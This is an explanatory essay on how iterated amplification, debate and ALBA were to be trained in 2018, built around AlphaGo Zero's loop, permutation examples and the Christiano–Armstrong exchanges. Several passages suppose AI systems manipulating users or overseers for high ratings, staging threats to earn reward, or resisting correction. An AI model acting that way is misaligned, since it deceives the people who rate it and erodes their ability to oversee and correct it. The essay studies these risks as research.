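# How amplification and debate were to be trained in 2018, before pretrained language models

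## Training methods and language models as they stood in 2018

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on questions that people can neither answer nor check on their own. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in papers published in 2018. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the system being trained, and the system then learns to give that answer by itself. In debate, two AI systems argue over a question, and a person watching decides which one won. The researchers modeled both methods on a program that plays the board game Go, at a time when the field was only starting to build on large language models.

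### Where a training signal comes from

A learning system needs a training signal, such as labels, demonstrations or rewards, that indicates how well it is doing. The mathematics of machine learning usually assumes this signal is given, but OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that in practice someone has to supply it. A wrong signal can produce unwanted behaviour.

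*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the source of their training signal. The signal is algorithmic if a program can compute it, as with the final score of a game, and human if a person has to demonstrate the task or judge the result. The remaining tasks are "beyond human scale", meaning that no person can perform them or understand them well enough to judge someone else's attempt. The paper's table pairs each category with supervised learning, in which the learner copies correct answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries things and collects rewards.

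| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

According to the paper, most machine learning in 2018 consisted of image classification and similar labelling tasks, or game playing and similar tasks with a scripted reward. Researchers had begun to explore reinforcement learning from human judgments, but they had no general method for the tasks in the right-hand column.

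The transit system shows why. A city could train a model to imitate human planners' opinions, but those may be far from the best available. It could instead wait to see how each system turned out, but each data point would then take about ten years to arrive. In such cases, people tend to pick a stand-in that they can measure quickly. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system that optimizes satisfaction scores hard enough may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

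*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) separates tasks that a person can perform from tasks that a person can only judge. The amplification paper groups both together as "human". Judging is often much easier than doing, so a system that learns from judgments can learn to do more than one that learns from demonstrations. It is still limited, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice, and an explanation of the flaw may have flaws of its own.

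### Five ways to train a model

The learner is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the outputs score better on the training signal. Training from scratch means starting from random weights rather than weights already trained on other data.

In supervised learning, the network sees inputs paired with correct outputs and learns to produce the right output for each input. For example, someone labels thousands of pictures of handwritten digits, and the network learns to label new ones. Imitation learning applies a similar idea to behaviour, training the model to do what a demonstrator would do in the same situation. A person might steer a robotic gripper to pick up a block, and the robot learns to make the same movements. The demonstrator's ability limits what the model can learn.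 Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* that a learner which only imitates people will never find the insights that people have missed.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward but no demonstrations. For many tasks nobody can write the reward as a formula, so the system has to learn it from people. They judge samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system trains with those predictions as its reward. People have to judge only a fraction of the attempts, because the second model can score the rest. Irving and colleagues mention a simulated robot that has to do a backflip. Anyone can see whether it landed, even though hardly anyone could perform the flip by controlling the robot's joints by hand.

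Distillation trains a fast model to produce an answer in one call that a slower process needs many calls to reach. For example, a chess program might examine thousands of continuations before each move. A network can be trained to predict the program's move directly from the board position, usually with some loss of quality.

Self-play means training an agent by having it compete against copies of itself. Two copies of a noughts-and-crosses player start by placing marks at random, and the habits that win games become more common. Irving and colleagues note that each player need only beat a random opponent at first, and that as one improves, the other faces a harder task.

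### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, combined self-play with distillation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described it in *Nature* in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by studying human games, and one of them beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. AlphaGo Zero skipped the study of human games (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

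1. The researchers gave a neural network random weights. The network takes a board position and returns two things: a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a number *v* that estimates who will win. The part that proposes moves is what Go researchers call a policy network; the part that estimates the winner is a value network. AlphaGo Zero has one network for both jobs.
2. Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It plays out 1,600 short lines of imagined play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried. Where a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position once, and the program updates its averages for all the moves that led there. The moves that the search visited most often become a new set of probabilities, **π**.
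3. The program picks its move from **π**, for both sides, until the game ends. The rules of Go then settle the winner, *z*, recorded as +1 or −1.
4. The network trains on the stored positions. It learns to predict **π** (what the search concluded) and *z* (who in fact won).
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which therefore reach better conclusions, and the network trains on those.

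The fourth step minimises a single quantity, in which θ stands for the network's weights:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows as the network's prediction of the winner gets worse, and the second grows as its move probabilities move further from those of the search. The third keeps the weights small to reduce the risk of memorising the training games. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) classifies the whole procedure as reinforcement learning but this fitting step as supervised learning.

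The loop works because search picks better moves than the network that guides it. Looking ahead exposes mistakes that a first impression misses, so **π** is nearly always a stronger guide than **p**, and the network can keep learning from it. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

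After a longer training run of 40 days, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability without any search, was rated 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program. But its rating was close to the 3,144 of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search, ran on 176 graphics processors and beat the European champion. Distillation had trained the network to play almost as well without search as the 2015 version did with it.

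AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it was given the rules of Go. It used them to compute the position after each move in its search and to score finished games, so it didn't need people to judge who was winning.

Expert iteration is the general method of training a network to predict the result of a search that uses the network itself. On 19 October 2017, a day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Paul Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which proposed adapting the method for AI safety by replacing the tree search. A question-answering system could split a question into parts, answer each part with a further call to itself, and then learn to give the combined answer directly. Christiano wanted this because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knew how to write one that tracks what people care about. Improving a well-meaning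 system by letting it think for longer might not require one.

"AI safety via debate", by Irving and colleagues, describes AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, as an instance of debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. A beginner cannot tell whether a single move by AlphaZero is good. But if a second copy replies and the two play to the end, the beginner can count the score.

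Amplification and debate both borrow from AlphaGo Zero, but neither has its external objective. Christiano and colleagues name this lack as the key difference between amplification and expert iteration. A commenter on Christiano's 2017 post pointed out that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, so the learner gets a true signal from the start. A question about transit policy has no final score, so the signal has to come from the way a person combines the partial answers in amplification, and from the person's verdict in debate.

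### Language models between May 2018 and February 2019

Researchers at the time normally trained a new model from scratch for each task. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the AlphaZero method to chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network from random weights for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

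In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, typically the next word given the words before it. This needs no labels, because the text itself contains the right answer, so the training material can be very large. Researchers then adapt the model to a particular task, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples. This second stage starts from weights that already encode a good deal about grammar, word meaning and the subjects people write about, instead of from random weights.

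The debate paper came out in May 2018, a month before OpenAI released the first of its GPT models, now known as GPT-1. In October 2018 Google researchers published BERT, a model pretrained to fill in words hidden from a passage. The amplification paper followed later that month. Its experiments used a Transformer, the same type of network as GPT-1, but one trained from scratch on sequences of abstract symbols. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019.

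In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained GPT-1 on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it for 12 language tasks and beat the best earlier results on nine. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, against 77.6% for the previous best system, and correctly answered 59% of a set of reading questions from school exams. It scored only 56%, below an older system, on a small data set of about 2,500 examples that tested whether one sentence follows from another. All 12 tasks involved picking an option, sorting sentences into classes or rating how similar two sentences were. None required the model to write a reply, and each needed its own round of fine-tuning.

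Irving and colleagues wrote that dialogue models without restrictions on subject remained "far from human performance" and were hard even to evaluate. They gave this as their reason for starting with debates that use no natural language.

GPT-2 was more than ten times the size of GPT-1 and learned from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could continue a prompt with coherent text for a page or more. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree without training for those tasks, if prompted in the right way. This was new. The GPT-2 paper (Radford 2019) described existing systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists".

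GPT-2 still fell far short of human performance. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it scored about 71%, while people score above 92%. It repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Even on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it could do much worse on technical subjects. OpenAI listed "more capable dialogue agents" among the things people might one day build with such systems.

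## ALBA (2016): a design that assumed the imitator

Christiano had worked out the main loop of iterated amplification before AlphaGo Zero appeared. In February 2016, while at UC Berkeley, he published ALBA, a scheme for training an AI system that becomes more capable than its users but stays aligned with them, meaning roughly that it keeps trying to do what they want. ALBA alternates between a slow process that makes good decisions and a fast learner trained to imitate them. It assumes a learning algorithm that could learn to handle messages in ordinary language as a person does, which nobody had in 2016.

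### What each agent learns, and from whom

In his January slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) describes the aim as taking whatever AI technique works best and building an aligned version that is nearly as efficient. If the aligned version is much less efficient, developers have a reason to skimp on alignment. For reinforcement learning, the missing piece is the reward function. ALBA builds it in rounds, starting from a person's own judgement.

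1. A person, H, trains a fast agent, A₁. The agent learns to take the action that H would rate highest on the spot. It works much faster than H but decides no better, because H's ratings are all it has to learn from.
2. A₁ gets more time, memory and computation. For example, many copies of A₁ might each work on part of a problem, with or without H directing them. This is the amplification step. The combined system is slow and expensive, but it should make better decisions than either H or A₁ alone.
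3. The combined system takes over H's job as teacher. It rewards a new learner, A₂, which ends up about as fast as A₁ but more capable.
4. Amplifying A₂ produces the teacher for A₃, and the cycle continues.

Suppose the task is answering letters to a city council. A₁ learns to write the reply that H would approve after a minute's reading. Fifty copies of A₁ could then check the facts in a draft, compare it with earlier letters and look for misreadings. Their combined judgment should be better than H's quick one, and A₂ trains on it.

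Each learner tries to maximize only the reward for its current action, so any foresight has to come from the teacher. The learner has an incentive to avoid a reply that will cause trouble next month only if the teacher foresees the trouble and gives the reply a lower reward.

The teacher takes a lot of compute to run, which limits how often the learner can consult it. In 2017 Christiano gave an example of overhead he would accept. Learning the reward and making the agent reliable would add 10% to the compute used in training. The teacher would take 1,000 times as much compute to run as the learner but would judge only one action in 10,000, adding another 10%. The learner would have to infer from this very small sample how the teacher would judge every other action. Christiano's slides list this among the unsolved problems, as "semi-supervised learning".

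The slides also don't specify how the expert trains the first agent. They list as options imitation learning, feedback from the expert, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a person's goals by watching them act.

### A program with the learner left out

Christiano also wrote the scheme as a Python program, in the public code repository *paulfchristiano/alba*, to say precisely how the system would work. One file, *capabilities.py*, defines stand-ins for powerful AI abilities that did not exist yet, including `Imitator` and others for reinforcement learning and for a hybrid of imitation and reinforcement learning. The central function, `ALBA(H, n)`, is supposed to return an agent that is aligned with H but much smarter. According to the repository's notes, it will not work until someone replaces the hybrid stand-in with a real algorithm.

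The amplification half does exist as code. It is based on HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", an idealised arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Whoever runs the program sees a message and types commands. `ask` starts a new agent on a subquestion and returns its answer, `view` expands a hidden part of a message, and `reply` sends an answer to whoever asked. Agents carry no memory between conversations unless the asker deliberately continues an earlier one. To take over this role, an imitator would have to learn to read a message it has never seen, decide whether to split the question, and write a sensible reply.

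One version of the program does run, though the notes include the remark "good luck getting it to do anything". It replaces the learner with a "memoizer", which stores what the person did in each situation and repeats it exactly if the identical situation comes up again. The memoizer can't generalise, so it passes anything new back to the person. Two messages in ordinary language are seldom identical, so the person ends up doing nearly all the work.

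The design would still have been incomplete with a real learner. paulfchristiano warns of "deal-breaking problems" marked in the code, and writes that the system would definitely not be aligned if someone ran it with powerful AI.

Other safety researchers regarded the imitator as an open problem too. Taylor (2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists eight topics, one of which is "robust human imitation", or how to train systems to effectively imitate people doing complex and difficult tasks.

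### Ordinary machine learning as imitation

In the same month as ALBA, Christiano (2016) argued in *How common is imitation?* that imitation of a simpler kind was a dominant way of training machines, although few researchers thought of their work in those terms. Object recognition systems copied the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copied translators, and voice transcription systems copied transcribers. The exceptions were reinforcement learning and game playing, and even in reinforcement learning, researchers had become interested in imitation because good rewards were hard to write.

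Christiano thought these methods might just stop working as they grew, so that developers would replace them or add something else. He did not expect them to become dangerous.

This makes ALBA's assumption look less strange, but only partly supports it. A picture label or a translated sentence has a fixed relation to the input, and the system never has to decide what to do next. An ALBA agent would have to copy how a person approaches an unfamiliar question. The 2016 examples were evidence that machines could learn from human answers, but much weaker evidence that they could take a person's place in a conversation.

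### When the learner cannot match the person

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano examines a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does it. To make "in its situation" precise, he imagines the user operating the machine by remote control. A copycat is appealing because it offers a kind of safety that anyone can understand. It will not plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place.

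Christiano thought that the demonstrator's ability need not limit the copy, because the demonstrator can use AI help. One system might handle a robot's basic motions while a person combines them, and a second system could then learn from the result. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another post on his blog, he writes that this could take performance far beyond human ability. He thought the main difficulty was that learning to imitate someone is often harder than learning to reach the same goal by other means.

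His example is a robot learning to stack blocks. The human demonstrator succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot can stack blocks too, but needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over in almost exactly the way the human does. Suppose it fails with probability *f* and stacks slowly the rest of the time. Since the human never stacks slowly, the two behave alike only when both fail:

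$$P(\text{same behaviour}) = 0.05 \times f$$

This is largest when *f* = 1, so the "best" imitation is to fail every time. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, leads to the same result. The divergence from the robot's behaviour to the human's is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the human does so with probability zero. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.

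The demonstrator wants the learner to stack slowly and successfully, which the demonstrator never does. So the promise that a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do" fails once the learner is less capable than the person, and in this case nobody would want the promise kept. What the learner does instead depends on how it approximates behavior it cannot match.

Christiano's fallback was to have the robot maximize something, either the demonstrator's goal, which it would have to infer, or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A rater would presumably score a slow stack high and a collapsed pile low, which solves the robot's problem. Christiano called maximization a sensible response and the only one researchers really understood at the time. But he wanted to repair direct imitation if he could, because maximization has its own problems.

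In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he tries to fix this by having the person do the task in a way the machine can copy. The setup has a human called Hugh and two AI systems, a learner called Arthur and an evaluator called Eva. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva tries to tell their attempts apart. Arthur is trained to pass for Hugh, while Hugh tries to pass for Arthur as far as he can while always completing the task. In the block example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds, and Arthur could then match him by succeeding.

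The design extends generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data. In this version, the source of the real data cooperates with the learner. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. The evaluator may learn to classify anyone who collects a star as human. A learner trained to satisfy that evaluator would chase stars and score badly, even if it could otherwise play as well as the person. The player can prevent this by not collecting stars.

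Arthur can learn a task only if he and Hugh can both do it in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross the room, but Arthur can't learn to do it by imitating Hugh. The trained agent may therefore be much weaker than either of them, and amplification would have to make up the difference. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur, which gets harder as her model gets more complicated.

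Christiano wanted something like this because he expected machines that neither approval nor imitation alone would suit. He thought approval, in which a person rates each action, suited learners too weak to fool the rater, while imitation suited learners strong enough to reproduce what the person does. A real system might be able to manipulate its user well before it could imitate a person.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

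In 2018 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, summarised Christiano's scheme under the name "iterated distillation and amplification". Like Christiano's 2017 post, the summary draws on the analogy with AlphaGo Zero. It reduces the loop to two operations:

$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

In Cotra's example, H trains A₀ to do a personal assistant's job as H would. H then has one copy of A₀ find a time for a client's team meetings, another handle the lunch order and another handle the household budget, and combines their results. A₁ learns to produce the combined result quickly by itself.

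The distillation step could use different training methods, which Cotra arranges on a spectrum from narrow to broad. Narrow methods keep the learner close to what people already do or would endorse step by step, while broad ones let it discover new ways of acting.

| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Occasional reward for how satisfied people are with the outcome | Frequent reward for how reasonable each action looks |
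| Inverse reinforcement learning | Infer people's deepest long-term values | Infer what people want in the short term |
| Imitation learning | | Do what the expert would do |

Imitation is generally the narrowest and least risky of these, because it keeps the agent within the range of known human behaviour. Broad rewards are riskier, because optimizing even a nearly correct proxy for what people care about can be disastrous. Imitation alone discovers nothing new, so in Cotra's summary the missing ability comes from amplification. Suppose copying is perfect, the first agent is useless, and H has two helpers in each round. A₁ would then match one person, A₂ a team of three, and A₃ a team of seven. In general, Aₙ would match a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people who all behave as H would.

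Narrow reinforcement learning gives up some of this protection. Readers of the summary wondered whether an agent rewarded for reasonable-looking actions might set up situations that made some action look especially reasonable, for example by creating a threat so that it could be seen defeating it. Christiano replied that rewarding each change in how good the situation looks to a person would remove that incentive, since the agent would lose as much reward by creating the threat as it gained by ending it. The reader answered that those changes add up to the value of the final situation, so the agent would again be maximizing outcomes. Christiano accepted this over short periods, where a person can still follow what the agent is doing.

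I think imitation's advantage also becomes harder to keep with each round. H and several copies of the agent may reach an answer through a long series of steps, and a fast model then has to reproduce that answer in one step. If it can't, the block-stacking problem arises again, with the team as the demonstrator.

A₀ had to understand instructions in English, write emails and arrange meetings nearly as well as H. Cotra wrote in the summary that this required a far more powerful form of imitation learning than existing systems could manage. Yet the summary's pseudocode starts the agent from random weights. A random agent can't help H, so in the first round the learner would only be copying what H does without help, and it would have to learn English and office work from that alone.

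Some researchers still defend imitation as the safer choice. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each is wrong. Christiano made one of the six arguments in 2016.

### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, doubted that the loop could preserve alignment even if the distillation step worked. In a post also titled *ALBA*, he argued that "aligned" has no clear meaning apart from an agent's capabilities.

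He imagines a reward function that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people have thought to test. H passes it to the first agent, which passes it unchanged to the next, and so on. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to push the world into circumstances nobody considered, where maximizing the same reward is disastrous for people.

Christiano replied that by "aligned" he meant an agent that is trying its best to do what people want. If people can plainly see that a reward conflicts with their interests, for instance because it would take away their control, an agent that gives this reward to its successor has already failed to do its best. Armstrong answered that finding out what people want in exotic circumstances is the core of the problem. Christiano thought an agent could try to help someone without knowing in advance what that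 person wants. He conceded that a learner might behave catastrophically in situations unlike its training, but considered this a general problem of reliable machine learning, separable from the choice of reward. Armstrong said this probably summed up his whole objection.

Another commenter questioned whether the example described ALBA. ALBA's amplified teachers are supposed to give better feedback than H could, so the reward should improve each round instead of keeping H's blind spots. Since each agent maximizes only its next reward, it should also be incompetent, rather than dangerously effective, wherever the teacher's feedback is poor. This second point depends on the teacher's errors being too random to give the agent useful direction, which no one in the exchange established.

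Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, restated the objection against Cotra's version. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Armstrong accepted that some process could probably ensure that if one agent is aligned on its tasks, using the courses of action open to it, the next agent will be aligned on those same tasks with those same options. But the next agent will also get harder tasks and more options, and good behaviour with the old ones does not determine how it will behave with the new ones.

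He also described how harmful behaviour could enter through H. Suppose H asks several copies of the agent for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good. Distillation then favours whatever produces plans that H accepts quickly. After a few rounds the agents may be very good at manipulating H, who by then depends on them to notice problems. This worry applies to imitation as well as reward, because a faithful copy of the whole process would include the effect of H's selection.

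A commenter responded that Cotra's summary had left out corrigibility, which is central to Christiano's case. A corrigible agent tries to be helpful and to keep its user in control, without needing a complete account of the user's values. The hope is that agents learn this attitude from H and that it survives small errors, so a slightly imperfect corrigible agent should still allow correction that an agent with slightly wrong values might resist. The commenter conceded that this tolerance for error might turn out not to exist. Armstrong remained doubtful, partly because corrigibility does not resolve the inconsistencies in what people want.

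Later in 2018 Christiano and Armstrong agreed on the definition of "aligned" that the argument required. An aligned agent takes no unaligned actions, and it judges its more capable successor in a way that keeps the successor aligned, including in how the successor judges the next agent. Armstrong accepted that this property would carry over from round to round. He found it much less intuitive than ordinary good behaviour, since H would have to instil it in the first agent.

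## The 2018 amplification paper: how the agent was to be trained

In ALBA, each agent in a series learned from an amplified version of the one before. The amplification paper that Christiano and colleagues published in October 2018 replaces the series with a single agent that trains continuously. Its teacher is a person working with copies of the agent, so the teacher improves whenever the agent does. The paper also specifies the learner, which ALBA had left open, as a standard neural network trained with ordinary supervised learning, so researchers could run the loop, at least on toy problems.

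The agent's job is to answer questions. The method has four components:

- H is the human expert.
- X is the agent in training, a network that takes a question and returns an answer in one call.
- Amplify^H(X) is the combined system. H receives a question, puts a subquestion to a copy of X, reads the answer, chooses the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of these writes a final answer.
- H′ is a second network, which learns to predict what H does inside the combined system. It can then take H's place, so that a person doesn't have to take part in every question.

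H asks the subquestions one after another because a later one may depend on earlier answers. OpenAI's announcement of the paper gives the example of defending a computer network. H might ask about attacks on the servers, then about attacks on the routers, and then about how the two kinds of attack could interact.

Some questions come with more background than a person could take in. For example, someone might want to know the main risks of a design described in a hundred-page document. X reads the whole document, but H sees only small parts of it on request. The hope is that H can keep splitting the question into pieces that depend on less of the document, until each piece concerns a single fact.

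### The four processes

Training consists of four processes that run at the same time.

1. The system draws a question Q, and H answers it with X's help. It stores a transcript of the exchange, τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A). The subquestions Q₁ to Q_k and the final answer A come from H, and the subanswers A₁ to A_k come from X.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts. It learns to predict each of H's subquestions and H's final answer from what came before.
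3. The system draws more questions, and H′ answers them with X's help. This combination is Amplify^H′(X). The system keeps only the question and the final answer, (Q, A).
4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning.

The first process has to continue throughout training because H responds to X's answers, which keep changing. Early on, most of those answers are nonsense, so if H′ were trained only on early transcripts, it would learn how H responds to useless subanswers but not how H responds to good ones.

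The pairs in the fourth process also go out of date, since a weaker X helped to produce the older ones, so Christiano and colleagues trained X on each pair about ten times and then removed the pair. The copies of X inside the combined system used a running average of X's weights over about 1,000 training steps, rather than its latest weights. In early experiments, this seemed to make training more stable without slowing it much.

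### A worked example

One of the paper's test problems uses permutations. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. Here is one for eight items:

$$1 \to 4 \to 7 \to 2 \to 8 \to 5 \to 3 \to 6 \to 1$$

So σ(1) = 4, and applying the rule twice gives σ²(1) = 7. Suppose the question is where item 1 ends up after 13 applications, which is σ¹³(1).

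H can look up a single step, such as σ(8), and always gets the correct result. For anything else H has to ask X. H's strategy is to halve the number of steps:

$$\sigma^{2n}(x) = \sigma^n(\sigma^n(x)) \qquad \sigma^{2n+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^n(\sigma^n(x)))$$

Since 13 = 2·6 + 1, this gives σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))). If X has already learned sixth powers, the exchange goes as follows.

| H's subquestion | Source of the answer | Answer |
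|---|---|---|
| What is σ⁶(1)? | X | 3 |
| What is σ⁶(3)? | X | 8 |
| What is σ(8)? | Lookup | 5 |

H answers 5 after two calls to X and one lookup. X then trains on the question σ¹³(1) and the answer 5, without the three steps that produced it.

Without X, H could keep splitting until only lookups remained. Each sixth power would become two cubes, and each cube would take three lookups. That makes 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 lookups, as many as following the arrows one at a time. The saving comes entirely from X, which has learned to give the sixth power in one call. With X, even the 63rd power takes only two calls and one lookup, because the system expands just one level of the problem at a time.

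X's errors therefore also carry over to the next level. If X is right about 95% of sixth powers and its errors are independent, the two calls will both be right about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in training, where the combined system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below. The loss can be temporary, because when X improves on sixth powers, the answers it learns from for the 13th power improve too.

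### The course of training

X starts with random weights, so if H asks it for σ⁶(1), the answer is an arbitrary symbol, and the combined system is no better than H alone. But H can work out values of σ² and σ³ without help, using two or three lookups, and X learns to copy those answers.

Once X can answer questions about squares and cubes, H can use it to find the fourth to seventh powers, since halving any of these exponents and rounding down gives 2 or 3. X then learns those powers, which lets H find the eighth to 15th, then the 16th to 31st, and finally the 32nd to 63rd. Until X has learned the lower powers they depend on, questions about higher powers get mostly worthless answers, and X trains on those answers too, though better ones gradually replace them.

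OpenAI's announcement describes training as a sequence of stages in which people first demonstrate small tasks and then help with slightly larger ones. In the paper's training loop, easy and hard questions arrive together, and X learns the easy ones first because only those have reliable answers. Nobody needs to schedule the stages.

Throughout training, the combined system should be a little better than X alone. As X learns to match the combined system, that system improves too. At first H does nearly all the answering, but later H mostly coordinates copies of X. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sophisticated X could eventually help with coordination too, by proposing useful subquestions. If everything works, the final agent approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. In the permutation example, each new level doubles the number of lookups that one call to X replaces.

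The loop works only if X trains on the subquestions as well as on the questions people care about. If X were trained only on 13th powers, it would never practise sixth powers, so H would never get a useful subanswer and X would not learn. The researchers therefore first picked how many binary digits the power would have, from two to six, and then chose the digits after the leading 1 at random. This made squares and cubes a fifth of all questions, compared with about 3% if every power from 2 to 63 had been equally likely.

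Anyone can list the subquestions for a permutation in advance, but to answer a question about city planning, H might ask about interest rates, bus drivers' shifts or soil conditions. Christiano and colleagues leave the system's designer to build a suitable range of questions around the ones of real interest. If the learner starts from random weights, that range would have to cover everything the agent needs to know, including the language in which H asks.

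### Why H′ should need less data than X

H is a person, whose time costs far more than a network's. The plan is therefore affordable only if H′ can learn from a modest number of transcripts and then produce as many training answers for X as necessary.

The permutation example shows why this is plausible. The system writes powers in binary, where 13 is 1101 and 6 is 110. To halve a number, H′ only has to drop its last digit, and if that digit is 1, it adds a lookup at the end. Beyond that, H′ only copies the item from the question into the first subquestion, X's answer into the second, and the last answer into the final reply. It never sees the permutation itself. X has a much harder job, because it has to read all the arrows of an unfamiliar permutation, up to 64 of them, and work out in one call where 13 steps lead. In the experiments, 7,000 queries to H were enough for this task, while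 training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples across such tasks.

Christiano and colleagues expect the advantage to carry over to realistic tasks, because choosing and combining subquestions with X's help is easier than solving the whole task without it. They also expect those tasks to need many more examples, and say that modelling H might require "a high-quality language model".

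That was a large requirement in 2018, because a planner deciding what to ask next about a tram line doesn't follow a rule like dropping a digit. H′ would need much the same ability as ALBA's missing imitator to take the planner's place, although it has to supply only one step at a time. The argument about data gives good reason to think H′ is easier to train than X, but much less reason to think anyone could have trained H′ on real conversations in 2018.

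### Discarding the subquestions

After training, X answers each question directly, without H, H′ or subquestions. Nothing forces it to retrace H's steps internally, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally won't.

They consider this an advantage because splitting a problem into pieces and solving each one separately can be much less efficient than looking at the problem as a whole. In the example above, all eight items lie on one loop, so eight steps lead back to the start and 13 steps lead to the same place as five. A network could learn to use the length of the loop, which H's halving strategy does not use. A system that had to split every question each time it ran could not take this shortcut.

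The disadvantage is that X's answers come without the steps that justified them, whereas a person can read a transcript of H coordinating and find the subanswer that went wrong. X may also behave differently from the combined system on unfamiliar questions, even if the two agree on the training questions. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought that making this distillation step safe was the approach's hardest challenge, and believed the 2018 paper had not focused on it.

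### Two senses of "from scratch"

Amplification starts from scratch in two senses. The agent, X, begins with random weights. The training signal also begins with almost nothing, since nobody supplies correct answers or a reward for the hard questions. OpenAI's announcement uses the second sense when it contrasts amplification with expert iteration, which "reinforces an existing training signal".

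AlphaGo Zero began with random weights but had an outside objective, because the rules of Go determined who had won each game. A researcher could also start amplification with a network that already knew a great deal and still have no outside measure of a good answer. The key difference that Christiano and colleagues name, the lack of an outside objective, therefore concerns the training signal rather than the initial weights.

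The expert iteration algorithm for the board game Hex shows exactly where an outside objective enters. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call the network the "apprentice" and the tree search that it learns to imitate the "expert". In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. To decide which move *a* to explore next, the guided search adds up three terms:

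$$\frac{R_a}{N_a} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N_a}} + \frac{w\,p_a}{N_a+1}$$

*N* is the number of times the search has visited the current position, *N_a* is the number of simulated games that tried the move, and *R_a* is the total reward from those games. The first term is the move's average result. The second favours moves that the search has seldom tried. The third depends on *p_a*, the probability that the apprentice gives the move, and it shrinks as the number of simulated games grows. The constants *c* and *w* set the weight of the second and third terms. The apprentice influences which moves the search tries first, but the results of the simulated games can outweigh its probabilities.

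With the apprentice network guiding it, the search won 97% of its games against the same search without a network. Doubling the number of simulated games in the unaided search raised its win rate only to 56%. Similarly, in amplification, X's quick answers let H answer harder questions than H could alone.

But amplification has nothing that corresponds to *R_a*. For permutations, a program could easily compute the right answer, but the training loop never uses that answer. The only standard is how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that if an outside measure existed, nobody would need H's decomposition, because an AI system could search for whatever predictor scored best.

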